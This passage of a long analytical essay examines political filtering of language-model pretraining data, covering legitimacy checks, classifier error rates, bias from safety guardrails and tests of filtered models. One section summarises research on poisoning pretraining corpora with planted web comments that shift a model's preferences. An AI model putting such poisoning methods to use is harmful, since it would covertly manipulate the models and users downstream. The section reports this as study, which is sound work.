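The claim that filtering has a "fundamental" effect also needs testing for opinions. Anthropic's filter had only a modest effect on the model's knowledge of weapons, and a forbidden opinion probably survives filtering more easily than technical instructions do, because its opponents quote it.

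Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that they exaggerate the danger, since governments can already ban foreign models and courts in liberal democracies restrain governments that try to censor. They answer that these safeguards depend on a strong rule of law, and that the First Amendment might even protect a private company that manipulated its own model. They want alignment research to continue, but with more openness, independent audits and competition between developers.

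Their argument fits a government mandate best. It also fits a company's secret filter if the filter serves the owner's interests, because users can neither see nor challenge it. That objection doesn't apply to the public institute, but its openness creates a different risk, because other developers can reuse its data without examining the filter. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, another open model, share seven training datasets. A political filter in one popular open dataset could affect several models whose developers never chose to apply that filter.

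### Why an unfiltered corpus isn't neutral

Defenders of political filters can reply that governments have already shaped the unfiltered corpus by publishing huge amounts of text and silencing their critics. Zuckerman's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* quotes Hannah Waight, a lead author of the study on Chinese state text, rejecting the idea that AI learns neutrally from the internet.

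Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that Waight's team fears governments may publish more state rhetoric once they see that it can influence models. The team wants developers to pay closer attention to what goes into their training data. If a developer filters nothing, the publishers with the largest budgets have the most influence over the corpus.

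This argument is a convincing answer to the view that leaving the corpus alone is neutral, but it is less helpful for deciding who should act. A government that censors its own press could make the same complaint about foreign media and use it to justify a mandate. A private company can cite the argument in good faith, but if it filters secretly, nobody else can check whether the text it deleted was common because of state pressure. The public institute could publish its counts for others to check.

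The argument also supports some deletions much better than others. Scripted news is common in Chinese because the state orders newspapers to print it. Party-political opinion in a country with a free press is common for many reasons, including that people want to write and read it. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the corpora Ceron and colleagues examined, but nobody has shown that coercion caused the difference. A developer who wanted to delete one party's columns would therefore need another justification.

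### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are a political position too. They also argue that doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, and that neutrality is hard to test for because nobody can fully observe a developer's intentions or predict the consequences of a choice. Equal treatment could also, in their view, make the model less reliable if one side's writing contains more misinformation.

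"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible" borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality is a matter of degree, and proposes eight ways to get closer to it. Four apply to a single answer: the model can refuse the question, avoid it, set out every reasonable view, or label the answer as biased. A fifth is for a chatbot to mirror each user's politics, although that might reinforce what the user already believes. The other three are useful for thinking about a corpus.

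One is uniform treatment. Fisher and colleagues write it as

*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*),

where *M* is the model's answer to a question *x*, and *K* and *L* are two different sets of background details, such as whether the user lives in a liberal or a conservative state. A filter could meet a similar condition. Its decision about a document should stay the same if someone swaps the names of the parties or countries in it and changes nothing else.

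Openness about bias is another consideration. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would show a system's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social policy, and list possible sources, including the training data and the teams that built and tested the model. Since leanings vary by country and language, each country and language would need its own label. The proposal leaves open who should decide what the label contains, and the filter raises much the same problem.

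The last is what they call "neutrality through diversity". Individual newspapers can be partisan while the press as a whole gives readers a range of views, and varied models could do the same. That variety would give a company that filters as it likes a good defence, but Fisher and colleagues say it doesn't exist yet, because most current models lean liberal and developers rarely disclose a model's leanings. The corpora are no more varied. Across the four pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues compared, the average correlation between political stances was 0.96.

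Ceron and colleagues write that giving every opinion an equal opportunity could extend to defences of Nazism. They think it matters more that the data's composition is "documented and legible", so that people can trace a model's behaviour to its cause.

Prioritising documentation is reasonable, but documentation can't make a filter fair. A developer could accurately record that it had deleted every article favourable to one party. Opponents could then count the deletions and object to them. They could also train a model without the filter if the data were open, but this would be very difficult if the company kept the corpus private.

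### Six checks for a political filter

People who ration health care have a similar problem. Nearly everyone agrees that patients with greater needs deserve some priority, but they disagree about how much. As Nyrup explains, Norman Daniels and James Sabin responded with four conditions for a legitimate decision: the reasons are public, fair-minded people would accept them as relevant, there is a way to challenge the decision, and some form of regulation enforces the other three conditions. Someone who loses can then see that the decision-makers considered the right things, even if they disagree with how those things were weighed. A political filter needs to meet these four conditions, and it also needs to be applied equally and be practical to reverse.

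**A published rule.** The developer should publish its definition of the text to be removed, along with the blocklist or the classifier's instructions and a record of changes. Abiri recommends public rulebooks and stable change logs for AI systems generally. A propagandist who reads a published blocklist can move to a new domain, so a developer could reasonably delay the release of new entries or keep a classifier's exact threshold private, but keeping the definition private would be much harder to justify.

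**Equal application to all sides.** The same rule should cover the developer's own government and every party, and the developer should measure errors separately for each. Ceron and colleagues used a classifier that found 75% of the right-leaning articles in a test set of American news but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If a developer used it to filter partisan articles out of a collection with 1,000 of each, about 250 right-leaning and 410 left-leaning articles would remain, so the corpus would tilt left even though the rule treated both sides the same. China's standard for training data fails in a simpler way, because its limits, though published in detail, target criticism of one government.

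**Reasons that opponents could accept.** People in any party could accept removing an article because a government wrote it and a newspaper passed it off as its own reporting, since they would want the same rule for their rivals. They couldn't all accept removing a column because it is "wrong about immigration." On one view described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a decision is legitimate if reasonable people can all support it, even for different reasons. For example, a nationalist might want foreign state media removed to protect the country's independence, while a liberal might want it removed to protect journalism.

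No neutral party can carry out this check. *The ethical canary*, a paper on setting priorities in health care, points out that people disagree about fair procedures and relevant reasons as well as about outcomes. A developer could ask a panel of randomly chosen citizens, but Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, find only limited support for this. On Daniels's view, the members don't represent anyone, because nobody elected them and nobody can recall them. Most such panels also get little press coverage. Still, a panel might raise objections that the developer's staff had missed. Hutton Ferris and Kniess estimate that one common format, with 10 to 25 people meeting over several weekends, costs £30,000 to £100,000, far less than training a large model.

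**A route of appeal.** A developer can't explain every deletion from a corpus of billions of documents, so appeals should concern whole domains or the filtering rule itself. A publisher could look up its site, see why it was on the blocklist, and ask somebody who didn't compile the list to review it. In the RefinedWeb trial, fewer than a hundred mistaken entries caused a significant portion of the removals, so even a modest appeal system could restore many pages. In the litigation that led to *Moody*, appeals courts disagreed about whether platforms could handle explanations and complaints on a larger scale. One thought explaining millions of decisions a day was too great a burden even for the largest platforms, while another thought they could expand their existing complaint systems.

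An appeal system can provide only limited legitimacy. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts. The board can make Meta apply its rules more fairly, but it can't explain why Meta should have so much power over public debate.

An outside auditor needs a random sample of both the deleted documents and the remaining ones. Without the deleted documents, the auditor can't tell whether the developer removed a missing view, never collected it, or kept it in the data but hid it through post-training. Ball and Hackemann want developers to release their data and policies at least to independent auditors. They also ask for better tests of finished models that don't need the developer's cooperation, because some developers are out of any auditor's reach and some states do the censoring themselves.

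**A way to reverse the decision.** A successful appeal can't put a document back into a model that has finished pretraining. The developer should keep the deleted text, review the rule before each new pretraining run, and let entries on a blocklist expire unless somebody renews them. A legislature that orders a filter could include an expiry date in the law. If the developer has released the model for download, copies trained on the filtered corpus will stay in use whatever the outcome of the review.

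The company's secret filter in the opening example fails every check that requires other people to know about it, even if the company has excellent reasons. The public institute has published enough for others to apply the remaining checks. A legislative mandate could also pass the checks, but only if the legislature let the same rule delete text from its own government.

### What Europe's training-data summary discloses

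The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a "common minimal baseline" for the training-data summary that the EU's AI Act requires. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary lists the large public datasets that a developer used. For text scraped from the web, it names the crawlers, gives the period of collection and describes the content. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that developers also have to list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of data collected. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A general description is enough for private datasets obtained from third parties without a commercial licence from the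 rights holders, unless the dataset is publicly known.

The Commission designed much of the template to help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. It is less useful to someone looking for political deletions. A large newspaper's domain may appear in the list, but the developer doesn't have to state in the summary which way the text leans politically, how a political filter was defined, or how many documents it removed. The template does ask for a general description of how the developer removed illegal content, so a company that deleted RT because of EU sanctions might mention it there. It wouldn't have to mention deleting lawful party-political commentary.

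The list of domains is also hard to interpret. An outlet might be missing because the developer blocked it, because it blocked the crawler, or because it is too small to reach the top 10%. A filter might also have removed most of a listed outlet's articles, because the ranking depends on how much the crawler collected. Developers could resolve most of these uncertainties by publishing how many documents they collected from each domain and how many their political filter removed. They can count both while the filter runs.

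## Running the filter: what it catches, misses and wrongly removes

A developer who runs a filter needs to know how much of the target text it missed and how much other text it removed. There seem to be no published error rates for a political filter that a developer has run on a pretraining corpus, so the two worked examples below apply error rates from research to hypothetical filters.

### Illustration: a perfect list of official sites

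Suppose a developer wants to remove Chinese state-coordinated text from CulturaX with an error-free blocklist of every government and news site that Waight and colleagues recognised.

1. About 3.1 million documents in the corpus match state-coordinated text.
2. Of these, 12.2% come from the listed sites, so the blocklist removes about 380,000.
3. The other 87.8%, about 2.7 million documents, stay.

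Every entry on the blocklist is correct, but the filter's recall is 12%, so it would cut state-coordinated text from 1.64% of the Chinese documents to about 1.4%. The published figures are not enough to calculate the filter's precision, because they don't include how many other pages on the same sites the blocklist would also delete.

Deduplication could make the blocklist even less useful. Suppose an official site and 49 commercial sites carry the same article. If the developer blocks the official site and then removes duplicates, one of the 49 copies survives, so the model trains on one copy of the article, as it would have without the blocklist. If the developer removes duplicates first, the blocklist removes the article only if the surviving copy is the official one.

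Comparing wording would catch far more of the 2.7 million documents, but it could also delete foreign news reports that quote official statements.

### Illustration: a filter for both sides

Suppose a developer uses the classifier from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* to remove both left-leaning and right-leaning documents. The main Olmo 3 corpus has 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. On a test set of 145 documents from the training data, the classifier caught 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones.

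| Step | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 1,770 | 1,000 | 1.77 |
| Share that the classifier finds | 81% | 89% | |
| Share that it misses | 19% | 11% | |
| Documents left after filtering | 336 | 110 | 3.1 |

The new ratio is 1.77 × 0.19 / 0.11, or about 3.1. The filter removes 84% of the partisan documents, but the remainder is more lopsided than before. The change in the ratio depends only on the ratio of the two miss rates, so even a very accurate filter can have this problem. Recall of 98% on the left and 99% on the right would double the ratio. The left's lead in absolute numbers still shrinks, from 770 documents to 226.

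The calculation assumes, not quite correctly, that every document the classifier mislabels stays in the corpus. A filter that deletes both sides also deletes a left-leaning document mislabelled as right-leaning. Because the test set had no neutral documents, we can use the published precision and recall to work out how often this happened. The classifier mislabelled 15 of the 81 left-leaning documents, ten as right-leaning and five as neutral. It mislabelled seven of the 64 right-leaning documents, two as left-leaning and five as neutral. If only the documents labelled neutral stayed, the ratio would fall to about 1.4 instead of rising to 3.1.

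Five documents on each side are far too few for a forecast, but the researchers' much larger test on news articles suggests that a filter would tilt the corpus to the left. The classifier's recall in that test was 0.59 for left-leaning articles and 0.75 for right-leaning ones. It labeled most of the articles it missed as neutral. Even if all the other misses were left-leaning articles that it labeled right-leaning, the ratio would rise from 1.77 to roughly 2.3.

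The starting ratio is uncertain too, because it comes from the same classifier. Ceron and colleagues warn that they may have underestimated the amount of left-leaning text, since the classifier often mislabels it as neutral.

A developer should therefore measure how much of each side the filter would leave in place, using a large enough sample. The developer would need about 310 documents from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 19% and 11%. Right-leaning documents make up only about 2% of the corpus, so finding 310 at random would mean reading about 14,000.

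### Mistakes on neutral text

In the news test, the classifier also labelled 14% of neutral articles as left-leaning or right-leaning, and a filter that used it would delete those articles. That is a serious loss if the developer wants the model to learn about politics from straightforward reporting.

The 14% doesn't apply to ordinary web pages. The articles came from the 94 most-visited American news outlets in 2019, and many of the neutral ones probably covered subjects that the parties argue about, which most web pages don't. The classifier flagged only about 6% of the documents in the main Olmo 3 corpus, including those it was right to flag, so it can't have wrongly flagged 14% of the neutral ones.

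The researchers did not test the classifier on neutral web pages, so the share of them it wrongly flags is unknown. Even if that share were only 1%, neutral pages would make up about a sixth of what the filter deleted.

Ceron and colleagues chose a classifier that would miss few partisan documents, even if it flagged some neutral ones, because a later step in their study could discard the false positives. A filter that deletes every flagged document has no such step, so a developer who reused the classifier would need to add one or accept more wrongful deletions.

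The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The classifier combines two large language models and took about 24 hours to process 100,000 documents on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, the 9.7 billion documents that remained in the Olmo 3 pool after deduplication would take 3,000 such processors about a month. A much smaller classifier was enough for Anthropic's weapons filter, but political leaning seems harder for small models to learn. The two small models that Ceron and colleagues trained had F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the pair of large models.

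### Text unlike the training examples

Small classifiers also do worse on types of text they weren't trained on. Volf and Simko trained classifiers of political leaning on nine of ten datasets at a time, including news, tweets and party platforms, and tested them on the one left out. One model had an average F1 score of 84.9 out of 100 on the types of text it was trained on and 64.1 on the type left out. A larger model's score fell from 75.4 to 66.2. The drop was much larger after training on a single type. A classifier trained only on descriptions of political podcasts scored 99.5 on other podcast descriptions and 62.5 on everything else.

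All the text was American and in English, and a web corpus is more varied than ten datasets, so a developer should label a fresh sample from the corpus before trusting a classifier's score.

Deciding whether a text is about politics at all was much easier. One model scored 97.8 on familiar datasets and 92.5 on unfamiliar ones. A filter that removed all political text would probably be more reliable than one that removed only one side's opinions, but it would delete much more reporting and history.

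Volf and Simko's classifiers also read only about the first 256 words of a document. Volf and Simko found that this made no measurable difference in their datasets, because the position of most texts was clear early on. The limit could matter more in CulturaX, where state-coordinated passages often share a page with unrelated items, because the classifier would miss any passages beyond it.

### Comments that somebody planted

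Some political text gets into a corpus because people post it on sites they don't own. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often planted comments would reach a training corpus. They simulated the comments without posting anything on real sites, then ran the pages through Olmo 3's extraction and filtering steps.

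They estimate that 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would succeed. Most would fail because few pages have comments. That rate is low, but Wikipedia supplies an even smaller share of the documents in the Olmo 3 corpus, 0.067%.

The ordinary filters rejected most pages with planted comments, but not because they detected the planted comments. They kept 5.5% of these pages and 7.2% of the same pages with their original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. A blocklist of propaganda sites wouldn't help much either, because the comments would be on other people's sites.

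To test whether such text affects a model, the researchers trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The planted text favoured one of two competing brands, such as Boeing over Airbus, so the experiment tested commercial preferences, not political ones. In the strongest version, it made up 0.1% of the training text. The base models favoured the promoted brand in 72% to 74% of tests, compared with 52% to 55% for models trained without the planted text.

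The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained no planted text. The effect shrank from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. This is encouraging for a developer whose filter misses some planted text. But the largest model was tiny by commercial standards, and a political preference might survive better if the fine-tuning examples leaned the same way.

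When the researchers planted only a hundredth as much text, its effect on the largest base model fell from 19.0 points to 11.2, so a filter that caught 99% of such text might leave more than half of the effect in place before fine-tuning. In the smallest model the effect fell much further, from 18.6 points to 3.0, so small models may be a poor guide to how well a filter would work on large ones.

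Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments from pages before training, or filter them separately from the main text. Removing them would also affect ordinary political discussion, because many people who never publish an article express their views in comments.

### Whose writing the filters drop

Filters designed for other purposes have a longer record of removing some people's writing more than others'. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues examined C4, an early open corpus whose developers had deleted every page containing a word from a list of offensive terms. This removed much more than pornography, including harmless pages by gay and transgender people, sex educators and sex workers, as *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) points out.

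In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues built a quality filter similar to the one used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Wealth, education and urbanization are all related to how Americans vote, so such a filter could change the political mix of a corpus without assessing any document's stance. In 2024, Lucy and colleagues studied whose text gets filtered out, using the descriptions people write of themselves on their websites. They found that filters meant to keep only English text can fail to recognize English from some parts of the world.

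More recent audits compare several filters on the same text and show that filters can have opposite effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how many mentions of people each filter removed from samples of Common Crawl. Their "post-colonial" group includes people born in former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
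|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Resemblance to web pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Both quality filters delete far more text than the word list and, unlike it, remove mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women. After the Reddit-based filter, women's share of the mentions of Western people would rise from 20.6% to 23.9%. Someone who audited only the word list would get the direction of the overall change wrong. The same could happen with a political filter, so a developer should measure the corpus before and after both the political step and the whole process. These figures describe whom the text mentions, not who wrote it, so Gururangan and colleagues' result about authors could still hold.

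Simple rules that few people examine can greatly change how much text a filter keeps. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus that the Chinese company Meituan built from 39.1 billion web documents. A conventional set of quality rules would have kept 32.6% of them. After the team removed some rules and relaxed others, the set kept 87.3%.

Li and colleagues changed the filtering rules because the rules were deleting useful technical documents. For example, a rule against pages with too few letters removed pages full of formulas. The team noticed this because they had labelled every document by topic and quality before filtering. They then exempted documents on mathematics, science and code from all the rules.

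Political text got no such exemption, and some of the old rules could easily remove some of it. One rule dropped pages of 50 words or fewer, which could include a politician's short statement. Another dropped pages that were almost entirely bullet points, which could include a party's list of election pledges. A developer who labelled political documents before filtering could count these losses for each party and decide whether to change the rules.

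### Reusing a safety filter

A developer might adapt an existing tool for detecting harmful text instead of building a political filter. Stranisci and colleagues tested seven such tools on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or region of origin. Four were pretraining filters: two word lists and two classifiers. The other three were guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's input and output while people use it. Their developers include Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba.

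The offensive-word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often than mentions of cisgender people and men:

| Tool | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

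These rates are so high because the researchers calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't mean that the word list would delete half of all sentences about men. The paper's conclusion also doesn't account for an exception to the pattern. The other word list, which contains slurs, flagged 3.5% of the transgender mentions and 5.7% of the cisgender ones.

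The results were most extreme for Central Americans. The offensive-word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned them and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, but one of the classifiers flagged only 0.4%. Rates so close to 100% may mean that many of the sentences came from similar pages, such as sexual advertisements, so these rates are weak evidence of how the tools treat mentions of Central Americans in general.

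The researchers also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. The share of harmless text in what the filters delete from a corpus may differ, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the tools disagreed, and these are likely to be harder cases. The students also agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.46). Still, they would have kept so many of the flagged sentences that a developer should check a sample by hand before letting any of these tools delete text.

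Politics was one of the main reasons the students gave for keeping text. They marked 54 sentences as political viewpoints worth keeping and 17 as slanted enough to remove. One sentence they wanted to keep accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as future voters. None of the four filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did. A developer who cleaned a corpus with one of these guardrails could therefore remove partisan opinions without intending to.

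Qwen3Guard has a category for "politically sensitive" topics, so it flags political text by design. Among the sentences that no filter had flagged, this category accounted for 22.8% of those Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe. Anyone who used it as an ordinary safety filter would also be filtering political text by Alibaba's definition of what is sensitive. A developer can avoid this by reading a tool's list of categories before using it and checking which category led to each deletion.

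## Testing what the filtered model knows and can recognise

If a developer deletes scripted Chinese state news from a corpus, the finished model might do as well as before on a general exam but be unable to give the date a policy took effect, because only the deleted articles included it. Or it might give the correct date but fail to recognise that a scripted article pasted in by a user was probably written by a government. The developer therefore needs separate tests of general knowledge, knowledge of the removed subject and recognition of the removed kind of text.

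Nobody seems to have published all three tests for a model trained without some kind of political text. The closest evidence comes from studies that filtered out medical, toxic or low-quality text, and from studies that trained models on extra partisan text.

### General knowledge

Small deletions from the training data have little effect on general exam scores. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4, an early web corpus, after removing documents that a classifier rated as toxic (obscene, insulting or threatening). Deleting 5% of the corpus lowered average scores on question-answering tests by 0.7%, and deleting 39% lowered them by 2.7%. Some of that loss may have come from training on less text.

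*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the two explanations. When the researchers removed every toxic sentence from a small corpus, 3.39% of the total, performance fell slightly. It fell by the same amount when they removed an equal number of harmless sentences instead. Without a control like this, a developer could blame the loss of political text for a decline that any deletion of that size would have caused.

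The likely damage from filtering also depends on the language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb corpora for pages from state-owned or state-influenced news outlets, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These outlets supplied 0.19% of the English pages in 2025 but 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. Governments control the outlets behind 58.5% of those Uyghur pages, so a filter that blocked controlled outlets would delete about a tenth of all the Uyghur pages, and an exam in English would not detect the loss.

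### Does political text lower quality?

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, provide evidence against the assumption that a model learns best from a clean corpus. A developer might rely on this assumption when removing political text that seems to make a model worse in general. The researchers made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the sample. They then trained models of different sizes on each version and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

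The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. They could even learn from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. The full study used models of up to 7 billion parameters and samples of up to 10 billion tokens.

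Developers still have reason to filter now, because choosing better text helps when computing power is more limited. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on text selected by one standard set of filters at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They extrapolated from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full collection, and they measured models before any post-training.

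Even so, the result weakens the case for removing political text on grounds of quality. If large models can learn from shuffled words, badly written political text is unlikely to do them much harm. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) similarly reports almost no change in general exam scores as the share of text from the forum 4chan rose. Both of the quality filters that Wettig and colleagues examined also increased the share of political text in the corpus, so they did not rate it as especially poor.

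Propaganda may be an exception, because much of it is well written and some of it is false. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. They found little such text in a brief check of Common Crawl, but the check covered academic subjects such as astronomy and world religions, not disputed political events.

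They also give a simple model of when filtering helps. Let *p* be the share of the relevant text that gives the right answer. Let *r* be the fraction of wrong text that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right text that it keeps. After filtering, the share with the right answer is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

The share of accurate text rises only if *r* is below 1. Suppose 80% of the text about an event is accurate. A filter that keeps 90% of the accurate text and half of the false text raises the share to 88%. If the filter still keeps half of the false text but only 40% of the accurate text, perhaps because it blocks whole outlets, the share falls to 76%.

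A developer could use this argument to justify removing fabricated reports about checkable events, but not accurate state news or opinions about how high taxes should be, since the tax question has no right answer in this sense.

### Knowledge of the removed subject

The strongest evidence that filtering can remove knowledge comes from medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that knew no medicine but still knew biology and everything else. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared document filtering with token filtering. Document filtering drops a whole page if a classifier rates it as medical. Token filtering keeps the page but doesn't train the model to predict the medical words and phrases. A stricter form of token filtering, called removal, also hides those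 words from the model by replacing them with a marker.

To measure the effect, they estimated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest models, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30 times, meaning that an unfiltered model could match the filtered one with about a thirtieth of the training computation. Token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. The slowdown grew with model size.

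Token filtering directly changes what a model learns to predict, so this measure may make it look more effective than it is. Rathi and Radford therefore gave the largest models multiple-choice questions from Indian and American medical exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on these, with little or no loss in other subjects apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering. When asked open questions, the filtered models often wrote nonsense, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

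Rathi and Radford tested how much their classifiers' mistakes mattered by randomly switching some labels between medical and non-medical. Even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to remove nearly all the medical text, along with much that is harmless, and then training a larger model that can learn enough from what remains. A political filter set this way would delete a lot of ordinary reporting. Political classifiers also tend to make more mistakes on one side than the other, a pattern that random switching doesn't reproduce.

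A model that knows nothing about a subject might also be harder to control when a user brings it up. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained after token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained after whole documents were removed learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Political filters normally delete whole documents, so they might cause the same problem.

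Refusing is also an easier task than the ones most people would set for a model trained without political text. Rathi and Radford suggest that, to refuse, their filtered models only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The models could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. A politically filtered model might similarly learn to decline questions about a war without being able to tell one government's account of it from another's.

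### Why politics is harder to separate than medicine

Medicine has a large specialist vocabulary, and much medical writing appears in specialist publications. Longpre and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters, having trained a series of models on the Pile, a corpus assembled from named sources, leaving out one type of source each time.

| Text left out | Share of the Pile | Biomedical questions | Academic questions |
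|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, a medical research archive | 15% | −5.8% | −1.5% |
| Academic papers from other fields | 13% | −0.9% | +2.2% |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.6% | −5.9% |

Removing medical papers did the most damage to biomedical answers. Removing academic papers didn't hurt academic answers, but removing general web pages hurt them considerably. Longpre and colleagues suspect that web pages and books cover academic subjects widely enough to make up for the missing papers. Each row describes a single model, so small differences may be due to chance.

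Political knowledge is probably more like the academic case. To keep a model from learning about an election, a developer would have to filter out parts of news reports, court judgments, histories and biographies. Rathi and Radford's results therefore don't show that a developer could remove political knowledge as cleanly.

Viewpoints are harder still to separate, because supporters and opponents of a policy use mostly the same words. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 on medical web pages. The best model Tonneau and colleagues tried scored 0.73 at judging whether search results supported Russian propaganda narratives. The study's human coders disagreed on 25% of the documents about whether Russia's economy could prosper under sanctions, but on only 5% of those about whether Ukraine's army had a Nazi ideology. A filter is likely to work better on narratives that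 make a concrete claim than on those that depend on interpretation.

### Recognising the removed kind of text

A model that never produces propaganda may still need to recognise it, for example when a moderator asks whether a post repeats a state narrative. Longpre and colleagues found that removing more toxic text from C4 made models write less of it but also made them worse at identifying it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The models that identified toxic text best had trained on a corpus with its least toxic documents removed.

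The toxicity case seems a closer precedent for propaganda than the medical experiment does. Rathi and Radford point out that a model trained without toxic documents has still seen their words in other contexts, so it can't use unfamiliar words to recognise toxic text. Election propaganda also uses ordinary words about elections.

Adding partisan text can change recognition in a different way. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit, after removing text that a classifier rated as hateful. They then fine-tuned every version to detect hate speech and misinformation.

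On one of the hate-speech datasets, the versions trained on left-leaning and right-leaning news had almost the same overall accuracy, 88.8% and 88.5%. But the left-leaning version did better on hate speech against Black people (89.9% vs. 88.8%), and the right-leaning one did better on hate speech against Christians (89.6% vs. 87.8%). For misinformation, each side's models were stricter with the other side's media than with their own side's. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown these differences, though most were small.

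The experiments suggest opposite predictions for a political filter. If Longpre and colleagues' result carries over, a model trained without one party's text would be worse at recognising that party's misinformation. If Feng and colleagues' result carries over, the remaining text would make the model lean towards the other party and treat the filtered party more strictly. Both could happen at once if the model flagged more of the filtered party's statements but was less able to tell the false ones from the true ones. A test should therefore count false alarms as well as misses. Feng and colleagues also warn that filtering political data risks censorship and excluding people from political participation.

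More recent studies don't settle the question, because none of them filtered political text out of pretraining. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) told models to adopt political personas. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but personas with different politics flagged different amounts of content as harmful, and on a politically targeted task they tended to defend their own side. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), by contrast, reports little correlation between a persona's politics and its decisions about hateful memes. A persona is only an instruction, so the model still has everything it learned from both sides.

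Extra political text doesn't reliably improve detection either. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) compares standard RoBERTa with a version given further pretraining on political news. The political version did no better in several tests, and in some it did worse. Generative models did better than RoBERTa and similar models on tasks that require world knowledge, such as detecting fake news.

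Tonneau and colleagues' results also suggest that background knowledge matters. Small classifiers trained on their labelled documents had F1 scores of about 0.5, while general-purpose models given only instructions scored between 0.60 and 0.73. The researchers think that 388 positive examples were too few to train the classifiers well, whereas the larger models could draw on what they learned in pretraining. If so, filtering out this knowledge could make a model worse at detecting propaganda. Nobody has tested this by comparing filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model.

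### A proposed test with paired models

A proposed test would use the three models described earlier for state-coordinated text in CulturaX: one trained on everything, one without the state-coordinated documents, and one without an equal number of other documents on the same political subjects. The developer would give all three the same post-training, then ask each to state, attribute and rebut positions from the deleted text, such as the claim that China is a democracy.

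| Task | What the model has to do | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
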